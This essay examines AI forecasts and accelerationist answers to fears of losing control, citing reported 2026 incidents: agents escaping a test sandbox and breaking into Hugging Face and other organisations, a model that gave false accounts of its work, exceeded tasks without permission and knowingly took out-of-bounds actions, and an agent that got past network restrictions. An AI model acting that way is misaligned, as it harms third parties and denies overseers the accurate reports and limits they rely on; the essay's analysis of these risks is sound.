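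In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that, overall, progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised this estimate to about 75%. Individual results varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, above the predicted $18 billion.

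Their figure for time horizons shows how much such grades depend on the forecast curve used for comparison. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the speed of a central run of their model, but at only 0.66 times the speed of the curve on an erroneous graph they had published with *AI 2027*. To their credit, they reported both figures rather than just the flattering one.

At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February the authors expected the takeoff somewhat later than their simple calculation suggested, because they thought growth in chips and staff would slow.

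Ramez Naam thinks even 75% is too generous, at least for research. In *AI 2027*, the best systems of July 2026 succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 11 hours. Naam finds that on OpenAI's own research tasks, systems working without human help that month reached the same success rate only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes, which are 44 times shorter. He admits that the two sets of tasks differ in kind.

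Larger panels of forecasters have guessed both too high and too low. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite, respondents expected the SWE-bench Verified score to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies actually earned. The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, has found that its panels underestimated progress on benchmarks.

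*Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that 53% of machine learning researchers surveyed in 2023 gave at least even odds to an intelligence explosion. The question described technological progress becoming more than ten times faster in under five years, once AI does most research and development. The researchers were not asked when those five years would start, so the result supports the idea of an explosion but is not evidence for or against forecasts about 2027.

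### The revisions of November 2026

The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts every few months. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "automated coder" was late 2029. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved his median to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizon was doubling faster than the forecasters had expected. Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder would need a time horizon of only one year instead of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change was a judgement, and much in these models rests on opinion. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines.

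METR's study of Anthropic then changed their minds within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. They define it as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

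They calculate from METR's estimates that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to thezvi.

When something happens that a model gave such a low probability, either the model or the measurement is wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model, although they couldn't work out which part of it had failed. But METR wouldn't be surprised if the total speed-up were only 1.3, and if a late switch to reinforcement learning caused it, much of the case for the revision would disappear. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, such as extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated,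 and these gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these methods rely on about a year of data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who also thinks progress is dangerously fast, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also complains that people who had listened to the AI companies should have revised their forecasts months earlier.

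Christiano has moved a long way in the same direction. In early 2025 he considered a gradual build-up more likely than a runaway explosion, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. By September 2026, his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. Ten weeks later, he told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He wants AI companies to pause. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he puts the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if they built AI as fast as they could.

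These forecasts come from a small group of people, most of whom have read the same report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes predictions of disaster within months as outliers and says that even in the AI safety community, most people expect such extreme risks to be a few years away.

### What would count against the open forecasts

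Each forecast that is still open depends on an assumption that events could undermine.

| Forecast | Main assumption | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: human-level AI by 2029 | Computing keeps getting cheaper, and ability follows | Judges can still pick out the machine after two hours |
| Barnett: 5% growth by 2035 to 2040 | Economic benefits follow capable AI within years | AI does most office work, but growth stays near 2% |
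| Erdil: all remote work automated around 2045 | Each major new ability takes years and far more chips | AI takes over whole remote jobs by 2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues: superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | AI caused Anthropic's speed-up, and the loop strengthens | Labs still depend on human researchers in 2028 without having slowed down |
| Naam: no explosion soon | Returns keep diminishing, and real research stays hard | AI goes from minutes to weeks of unaided research within a year or so |

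Christiano's forecast isn't in the table because no single outcome could refute it. He gave superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving by November 2027. Forecasters often score such predictions by squaring the gap between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Christiano would score 0.11 if superintelligence hasn't arrived by then and 0.44 if it has. A sceptic who had said 2% would score almost 0 in the first case and 0.96 in the second. It would take many such forecasts to show who has the better judgement, but the first arrival of superintelligence can't be repeated.

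Forecasts that assume nobody slows down also need to define what counts as slowing down. One reader who wanted to take Barnett and Besiroglu's bet proposed cancelling it if the major labs deliberately slowed their work. Another asked whether OpenAI had already slowed down by spending months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and the first reader wasn't sure. Unless forecasters settle this in advance, they could cite almost any safety test to excuse a failed prediction.

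Bets on extinction are also hard to settle because nobody could collect the winnings. The economist Bryan Caplan solved this by paying Eliezer Yudkowsky in advance, and Yudkowsky will owe him money if the world has not ended by 2030. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* records a similar bet that runs to the end of 2027. These are among the clearest forecasts about AI, although the stakes are small compared with extinction.

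### Claims too vague to test

Altman opens his essay with the claim that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," but doesn't say what evidence would show this to be false. He also writes that the 2030s may not be wildly different in the most important ways, such as love and family, but are likely to be wildly different in other very important ways. This is sensible, but it would fit almost any decade. Fortune reports Elon Musk's prediction that money will stop being relevant "at some point in the future", which can't be proven wrong because it has no deadline. Dario Amodei's forecast that AI will beat people "in almost everything" by 2027 has a date, but "almost" could allow for many exceptions.

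People who fear AI make vague claims as well. After METR's report, Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Zvi quotes a user called j⧉nus, who asked what would show that people hadn't already lost control three months earlier. An OpenAI employee known as roon complained that some people use such phrases to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Christiano's one-in-three chance is also hard to check, because it concerns AI that *could* overthrow the government, and such a system might exist for some time without anyone knowing, or might never try.

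The AI Futures Project's definitions are much better because they describe a choice a company would make. But no company is likely to have to choose between all of its researchers and all of its AI, so outsiders will have to look for indirect signs, such as a leading lab that stops hiring researchers while its models keep improving faster than before.

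## How do accelerationists answer the fear of losing control?

If a superhuman AI researcher arrives within a few years, people will have to control systems that understand AI better than they do. Some accelerationists expect people to fix AI's faults by using it, and others trust rival AI systems to keep each other in check. Some fear powerful humans more than AI, and a few don't mind AI taking over.

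### Why people might lose control

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, likes technology and thinks delaying it by even ten years usually does great harm. But Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, considers AI a new type of mind that could overtake ours, much as humans surpassed monkeys, and so puts it in a different class from telephones and aeroplanes.

Buterin's argument for worrying begins with "instrumental convergence", the idea that gaining resources and preventing anyone from switching you off help with almost any goal. A superintelligence whose goals differed from ours would therefore have reason to take what we need and stop us from interfering, even if it didn't hate anyone. Engineers could give it the goal of protecting people, but he says nobody knows how to do that in a way that would still work in unexpected situations. A hostile superintelligence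 might leave no survivors, whereas a nuclear war or an artificial pandemic would probably leave some.

Giving orders to such a system might not work for long either. Buterin asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old. Given enough time to talk, most adults could probably persuade the child to sign a paper setting them free. Competition would also weaken human control, because a country that waited for human approval of each decision would tend to lose to one that didn't.

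People usually learn from their mistakes, but they couldn't learn from one that left nobody able to correct the AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's May 2026 essay on superintelligence has the phrase "Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness" in its title. Shapira (2026) discusses the essay in *Eliezer Yudkowsky Post-Debate Reaction, Elon's New Frenemy*.

Sceptics reasonably ask for a detailed account of how the disaster would happen. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who worked on AI and later came to doubt that he should have, answers that any route people can describe today can be found without superhuman intelligence (*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, 2024). His answer is correct, but it makes the worry hard to refute, since a critic could refute every specific story without refuting the general claim. Buterin agrees that the whole hypothesis is speculative.

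Some opponents of regulation deny that superintelligence is possible. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's venture capital firm a16z, says that "the only way to simulate the universe is to be the universe." Shapira, in *I Called Out a16z Partner (Martin Casado) for Downplaying AI Capabilities*, takes him to mean that no AI could become a superhuman engineer. But people do engineering without simulating the universe, and an AI would only have to do it better than they do. Accelerationists who expect AI to end ageing can't use this reply, because they are counting on AI being that capable.

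### Does technology become safe through use?

Matthew Barnett expects AI to become safe in the same way as aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia. Ordinary people used these technologies under real conditions, which revealed problems that engineers fixed in the next version. He thinks pausing to reflect, or experimenting only in laboratories, would have achieved much less. Language models seem to him to be following the same path, since they have become better at doing what users want and more reliable at following their guidelines.

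Barnett is right that use reveals faults that nobody predicted. But after a plane crash, investigators can look for the cause and the manufacturer can fix its other planes. After a death under anaesthesia, the hospital can change its procedures. If an AI failure took away people's ability to correct AI, they couldn't fix the fault afterwards. The history of aircraft includes only recoverable failures, so it can't show that AI's failures will be recoverable.

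Barnett could answer that weaker models will make recoverable mistakes first, and that fixing those will teach developers how to build stronger models safely. Whether this works depends on how quickly developers learn compared with how quickly the models become more dangerous. Suppose today's generation of models has a 1% chance of causing an unrecoverable failure. If developers learn enough to halve the chance with each new generation, the total risk from all future generations is about 2%. If the greater power of each generation cancels out what they learned, the risk stays at 1% each time and reaches 18% after twenty generations. (The 1% is invented.)

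This argument is awkward for accelerationists because learning from use takes time, and faster progress leaves less of it between generations of models. The argument supports releasing models widely, but not training more powerful ones sooner.

Aviation also became safer partly because regulators could stop planes from flying. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, regulators grounded it worldwide in 2019, and American airlines couldn't carry passengers on it for about 20 months. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) adds that people have been quite good at giving up dangerous products, even very profitable ones, such as asbestos and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Buterin agrees that new technology often fixes the problems that older technology caused, but says this takes deliberate effort. The ozone layer is recovering because governments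 signed a treaty to protect it.

### What the 2026 incidents show

Barnett also argues that today's models seem ethical and thoughtful in the vast majority of conversations. He sees no evidence that this is an act, though he grants that it is logically possible. Asking for evidence of hidden hostility is fair, and the incidents of 2026 didn't provide any, though they did reveal another problem.

In the best-known incident, OpenAI's agents got out of their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Agents were later found to have broken into other organisations' systems too, including Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI also found more than 50 cases in which agents had posted users' images on photo-sharing websites.

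In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor and had sometimes given false accounts of what it had done. It had also gone beyond its assigned tasks without asking permission. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was also better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's work on safety systems, said it was difficult to build an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its limits. Customers want that persistence, so the problem is likely to recur.

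Britain's AI Security Institute found something similar in the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. In simulated cybersecurity tasks, the institute counted how often the model completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had fewer tests. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway, for example because it seemed harmless.

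These percentages don't measure how often the model would attack anyone in ordinary use. The institute tested it without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may sometimes have realised it was being tested. An older model might have tried the same attacks and failed, so part of the increase could reflect greater skill. But a model that can recognise a test might behave better in one than elsewhere, and the break-ins at Hugging Face and other organisations were real.

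Digital Trends describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as trying to complete their assignment, and none of this is evidence of a secret plan against humanity. But the argument from instrumental convergence doesn't depend on hostility, and an agent that treats its limits as obstacles to finishing a task is a minor example of the behavior the argument predicts. The false reports may be more worrying than the break-ins, because developers can fix only the faults they know about.

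Good behaviour in most conversations is also less reassuring when AI systems act on their own. If agents respected their limits in 99.9% of tasks and a company ran a million tasks a day, the agents would break those limits a thousand times a day.

An accelerationist can still see the year as a success for learning through use. Developers found the faults while the damage was limited, and they probably couldn't have found them by studying the much weaker models of 2023. OpenAI cancelled a planned product launch because of its test results. It intends to find the cause of the problem and keep training the same base model, this time rewarding the correct behaviour.

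So far, though, there is better evidence that OpenAI found the faults than that it corrected them. GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor at staying within its limits, even though it was more capable. Training that rewards correct behaviour works only if the graders can tell correct behaviour from a convincing report of it. OpenAI may not have found everything, since Rai (2026) notes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company expects its review might turn up more incidents.

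The Hugging Face break-in and the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra arose in testing and also came to light without any public release of the models. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a separate incident, in which an agent got past the company's network restrictions during a training run. OpenAI wrote that the industry hadn't solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer."

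### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, thinks people are worrying about too many things at once. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, distinguishes two ways a technology can improve itself. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball says that as far as anyone knows, this has never happened, and that even humans don't design better brains for their children.

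Ball opposes letting AI control the development of its successors. "No amount of technological progress is worth the forfeiture of practical human control," he writes, and he wants laws to enforce this worldwide. But he sees almost no evidence of strong recursion in METR's study of Anthropic or in the AI companies' own figures. METR found that progress had doubled on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that people usually specified those tasks.

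He does see plenty of weak recursion, and accepts that it could make AI considerably more dangerous within about a year. His remedies include placing outside evaluators within the largest AI companies, auditing the companies' safety practices, and publicly reporting worrying incidents even when no harm resulted. He opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI because the same skills could produce new medicines and materials, and because AI companies rely on AI to monitor their agents and help with alignment research.

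Ball distinguishes who is in charge from how fast AI improves. Escape velocity is about speed, so a company could reach it through weak recursion while people still chose every goal. A fully autonomous system could also run out of improvements to make. Evidence that humans are still in charge therefore doesn't show that progress is slow enough for them to manage.

Weak recursion could turn into strong recursion without anyone deciding it should. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes today's systems as assistants guided by human programmers, but says the trend could lead to a fully automated process. Anthropic's engineers already merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. If the same number of people checked it all, each line would get an eighth of the attention. If AI did the checking, people would be relying on AI to supervise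 AI. People could still set the company's goals in either case.

Ball is right to ask for practical control, and companies could test for it. They could record how often human reviewers reject what the AI proposes, or plant a fault in its work and see whether anyone notices.

He is less convincing when he says that an AI that finds a weakness in software only reveals something that was already there. The weakness may have existed for years, but it did no harm while nobody knew about it. Companies can usually repair software, so finding its flaws is often worth the risk. Nielsen worries about discoveries that have no such fix. He calls a cheap, simple method that would let a small group do catastrophic damage a "recipe for ruin". Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks people will probably discover one eventually and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner.

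### Can many AIs keep each other in check?

Many e/acc supporters trust competition to prevent any single AI from taking over. Buterin calls this approach "polytheistic AI". If many companies and individuals have powerful systems, a rogue one will face others of similar strength. Open-source models help by letting people run and study AI without a large company's permission. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) introduces an April 2026 podcast in which Buterin and Verdon debated open source and the concentration of power.

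Buterin doubts that the balance would last. He found it difficult to keep power dispersed within Ethereum, and many ordinary markets turn into monopolies. If AI improves itself, the strongest system might pull far ahead of the rest. Nielsen also thinks this is likely, because businesses based on information often end up with one or a few winners.

Under the growth equation, whether the strongest system would pull ahead depends on the returns to research. Suppose one lab's software is twice as efficient as its rival's. If the returns are 1.2, as in one of the earlier cases, the leader improves 1.15 times as fast as the rival and its lead grows. If they are 0.7, as in the other, it improves only 0.81 times as fast and the rival catches up. The accelerationists who expect AI to reach escape velocity therefore have the least reason to expect a stable balance between rivals. But rivals can also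 catch up by copying, and so far the leading companies have kept overtaking one another.

A large number of AI systems can still provide few independent checks. The Hugging Face incident involved more than a thousand agents, and agents that run on the same model probably share its faults. Even a lasting balance among AIs might not protect people. In the eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a balance of power among themselves partly by dividing up Poland.

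Competition also means that more people could misuse AI. Suppose, in another invented example, that a thousand groups each have a one-in-a-thousand chance every year of using AI to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 63%. If defences stopped 99 attempts out of 100, that chance would fall to about 1%. Whether it is safe to spread powerful AI widely therefore depends on how much easier attack is than defence.

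Open-source release also conflicts with learning from use, because a company can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers but can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Buterin supports open systems but acknowledges that they invite attacks. According to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026), he wants people to run models on their own machines, with cryptographic proofs to check them. Nielsen doubts that openness gives most people much power. He could in principle change his open-source browser, for example, but in practice he has to accept it as it is.

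### Are powerful humans the greater danger?

Some accelerationists expect safety rules to do more harm than AI, because somebody would have to enforce them. Many people who are not accelerationists share this view. Common Dreams quotes the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, who doesn't believe superintelligence is coming and thinks the risk comes from the people who control the technology.

Buterin is very worried that AI could concentrate power. Emperors had trouble ruling distant provinces because they couldn't watch everyone, but AI could do the watching for a modern ruler. Dictators have also needed soldiers, who might refuse to fire, and robot armies would remove that check. If governments created a single international body to build superintelligence, Buterin thinks it could easily become a world government.

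Buterin asked people on social media whether they would rather let one group monopolise advanced AI for ten years or delay it for everyone by ten years. He ran nine polls with several possible monopolists. A majority chose delay in every poll, and by at least two to one in seven of them. Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers tend to distrust central authority, so the polls are weak evidence of what the public thinks. They are still awkward for accelerationists, because people who strongly disliked concentrated power were willing to wait a decade to avoid it. However, the polls didn't let them choose faster progress for everyone.

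Concentrated power is a real danger, but it adds to the danger of losing control rather than replacing it. Nielsen argues that the underlying problem is how much power superintelligence gives to whoever directs it. A perfectly obedient system could do terrible damage if it served a dictator or a doomsday cult, and a system that obeyed nobody would have the same power.

Rapid progress may itself also concentrate power, because few companies can afford to stay at the frontier. Accelerationists who fear tyranny therefore have to show that speed would spread power faster than it concentrates it. The behavior of Apple, Google and Microsoft gives some reason for hope. They know far more about Nielsen than the East German secret police did, and he admits he is puzzled that they haven't behaved much worse, though they haven't had superintelligence to use.

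### Is it acceptable to hand the future to AI?

Some post-humanist accelerationists accept that people will lose control and don't regard it as a disaster. Even if an AI civilisation could be worth as much as a human one, someone who wants AI to succeed humanity presumably wants a wise or happy successor, not whichever system escapes first. Developers select models for passing tests and pleasing customers, which doesn't make the models good successors. People would need enough control to choose the successor and to wait if none was ready, so even a post-humanist has good reason to want alignment solved first.

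Barnett's point that people will probably lose control eventually is a fair challenge to anyone who argues for delay because of the billions of years to come. But people alive now could reasonably want to keep control for their own lifetimes, even if their descendants will lose it.

Some people building AI reject the idea of handing society over to it. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that the industry shouldn't accept such a "handover" and would probably have to change course to avoid one. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian complained that Wang didn't say that Meta would slow down or that the government should step in.

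Nielsen thinks people have already given up more control than they realise. He suggests that when someone says they have to build superintelligence because otherwise China will build it first, they are letting a system larger than any human make the decision.

### d/acc: speeding up defence

Buterin's answer is d/acc, which aims to speed up technology while taking the danger seriously. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) proposes putting more effort into technologies that help people protect themselves and that spread power, and less into those that make attack easier. He sympathises with e/acc's enthusiasm but thinks the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed.

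Buterin considers what would happen if people dropped any one part of his position, d/acc. Without defence, it would become a decentralised e/acc, and everyone would live with a constant risk of catastrophe until some strongman offered protection and stayed in power. Without decentralisation, people would depend on a central authority that might itself cause the trouble. He notes that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. Without acceleration, people would lose the benefits of new technology, while those who break the limits on development would get ahead. He concedes that efforts to limit nuclear weapons have worked so far, but he doesn't think such restraint can last forever.

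His favourite examples come from medicine. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that people stop without lockdowns. Buildings filter their air, and cheap testers warn people when the virus is present. Only 60% of people follow the advice to wear a mask or stay at home, but that is enough to stop the pandemic.

Several imperfect defences could together stop an outbreak, even if nobody knows who released the virus. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others, and clean air cuts that to 1.5. If 60% of people then take precautions that reduce the infections they cause by 70%, the average falls to 0.87. Because that is below one, each round of infections is smaller than the last, and the outbreak dies out.

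Defending people against superintelligence is harder. Buterin hopes to build AI as a tool that extends human abilities, and eventually to link people and machines so closely that they become superintelligent together. Nielsen is more pessimistic. He thinks technology tends to give control to the people who make it, and that devices connected to the brain could be misused in new ways.

Some AI safety researchers told Buterin that good defences might take decades to build, while superintelligence might arrive in a few years, so people would also have to slow down the dangerous work. He called this the most compelling criticism he had received. In 2025 he responded by suggesting that people who use, sell or develop AI should be legally liable for the harm it does. Owners of equipment that an AI took over to cause a catastrophe could be liable too, which would give them a strong reason to secure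 it. He admits that liability wouldn't restrain armies, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

If that wasn't enough, Buterin would support a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed their permission every week. The permission would cover every chip or none, so nobody could use it to favour a particular company. *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (Dobler, 2026) reports that by November 2026 he considered a brake on AI hopeless and was warning that only the few would have safety. If he is right about the brake, d/acc has to rely much more on building defences in time.

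Nielsen admires d/acc but asks who would pay for it. Safety often benefits everyone, including people who don't pay for it, so markets supply too little of it. The makers of Covid vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would have been better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. A government could make up some of the shortfall by buying air filters or paying for secure software, but AI companies would still have stronger commercial reasons to build more capable agents than to work on safety.

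Defensive technologies can also be hard to identify. Nielsen points out that many countries described their nuclear weapons as defensive. AI that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first, whether they want to repair the flaws or exploit them.

Even technologies that seem clearly defensive may not stay reliable. Buterin's plans rely heavily on cryptography, for example to share health data privately. But Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, reports that Buterin is concerned advances in AI could weaken the cryptography that protects private messages and blockchains.

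Nielsen's deepest doubt is about recipes for ruin. If none exist, he considers d/acc very sensible. If some do, better filters and safer software would be a good start, but people would also need a way to avoid discovering the recipes.

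## Can AI development be slowed?

Buterin wanted to slow AI down before he decided that doing so was hopeless. Many accelerationists never wanted to, and they say slowing it would be futile, harmful or both. Some believe technology follows its own course whatever people choose. Others expect that a rival country would take the lead, that rules would protect the companies already in front, or that a pause would only lead to a bigger jump later.

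### Does technology follow its own course?

Nick Land thought capitalism ran itself and used people as temporary hosts, which would leave nobody able to stop it. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), by the founders of Mechanize, reaches a similar conclusion from the history of invention. It compares humanity to a stream that will reach the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

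Accelerationists point out that inventors often make the same discovery independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. Isolated societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, currency and a professional army, after more than 10,000 years of separate development. AI seems to fit the pattern, since Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

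This is good evidence that one inventor's refusal changes little. If Bell had lost interest in telephones, people would have bought Gray's. But nobody was trying to stop either man, so the example can't show what happens when everyone capable of building something agrees to wait. The Aztec comparison is also consistent with very long delays, since the Aztecs still had no iron tools more than 2,000 years after they became common in Europe and the Near East.

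Barnett and colleagues accept that people can delay a technology, and describe the only real choice as whether to hasten automation or wait for others to begin it. But the argument over slowing AI is about timing. Even if they are right that automation is inevitable, it matters a great deal whether it arrives in 2028 or 2048. To show that sooner is better, they have to rely on the promised cures and abundance rather than on inevitability.

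In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago rejects total determinism and thinks people can influence which technologies come first. Buterin's d/acc depends on the same idea. The order can matter even if every technology eventually arrives. For example, it matters whether someone invents a deadly virus before or after its vaccine.

### What earlier restrictions delayed

| Technology | Restriction | Outcome |
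|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Biologists stopped some experiments in 1974, then adopted safety rules | A delay of a year or two for some experiments |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Tighter rules and public opposition, alongside rising costs | No new reactor orders from 1979 until the late 2000s |
| Human cloning | Bans in many countries after the cloning of Dolly the sheep | No confirmed birth almost 30 years later |
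| Nuclear weapons | A treaty against their spread, in force since 1970 | Nine countries have them |
| Strong encryption | American export controls and prosecutions in the 1990s | The restrictions collapsed within five years |

The recombinant DNA case is the most encouraging for people who want a pause. In July 1974 biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined genes from different species, because the experiments might create dangerous microbes. The following February, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists agreed to replace the pause with safety precautions. The American government issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them as the fears faded. By 1978 bacteria were making human insulin in the laboratory. Nobody knew in 1974 how large the danger was, though an accelerationist could say that it turned out to be small and the pause achieved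 nothing. The pause was temporary, whereas Bostrom fears that an AI moratorium might become permanent.

Nuclear power is a better example for accelerationists. The United States burned more coal and gas than it would have with more reactors, and the pollution killed people. Regulation was only one reason it didn't build more, since construction had become very expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly. France kept building reactors and came to get about 70% of its electricity from them. The American restrictions were harmful but not futile, because they helped hold back the country's nuclear industry for about thirty years. Accelerationists sometimes claim both that slowing AI is futile and that it would cause millions of deaths, but these claims conflict, because restrictions could cause those deaths only if they did slow AI.

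Barnett and colleagues reply that nuclear power was easy to give up because other fuels do the same job. They consider cloning a counterexample, but a weak one, because it would take decades to give anyone an advantage and only one generation has passed. That is fair, since few people urgently want a clone. They think nuclear weapons are a better test, because nothing else is as powerful and many countries built them despite efforts to control them.

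That test supports their case less than they suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, although many others could have built them. Governments can evidently forgo an overwhelming military advantage if they have allies to protect them and inspectors to check on their rivals. But the countries that already had the weapons kept them and built more, and the United States and China are in that position with AI.

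Nuclear weapons were also easier to control than encryption, because making the material for a bomb takes large, expensive plants, whereas anyone can copy encryption software. Training an AI model likewise takes vast numbers of chips, but once a company releases the model for download, anyone can copy it. Restrictions on training therefore have a much better chance of working than restrictions on copying.

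### How few companies would have to agree?

Very few companies train the best models. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate and that others will struggle to catch up. Google may be an exception. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and that Google says the last one ranks first on an independent index of coding agents.

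Even fewer companies control the supply of chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI models, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print the finest patterns on them. A few governments could therefore enforce a limit on new AI chips.

A fixed limit on chips would become less effective as software improved. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, and that better algorithms cut that number by a factor of 2.5 each year, the rate *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives for matching GPT-2. A developer would need 16,000 chips after two years and about 1,000 after five. Many more companies, universities and criminals could obtain 1,000 chips than 100,000. Controls on hardware can therefore slow AI development for years, but probably not for decades.

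### The pacing dispute of 2026

Employees of AI companies raised the issue of slowing AI development in a letter in July, and the head of Anthropic did so in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that two developments had convinced him of the need to pace AI development: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

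Amodei wanted outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, then limits that companies in democratic countries would agree on, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He didn't propose to stop training models. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when AI models couldn't coherently deceive people or launch cyberattacks. He compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models offer so much to learn from that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

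Sam Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators too. Demis Hassabis expressed support, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan, and that Musk didn't name any policy.

The companies then slowed some of their own work. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. On November 30 Anthropic said it had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that both companies kept releasing frontier models, and that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 earlier in November.

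*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also sets out principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and a speed limit on self-improvement. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help improve later models, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it.

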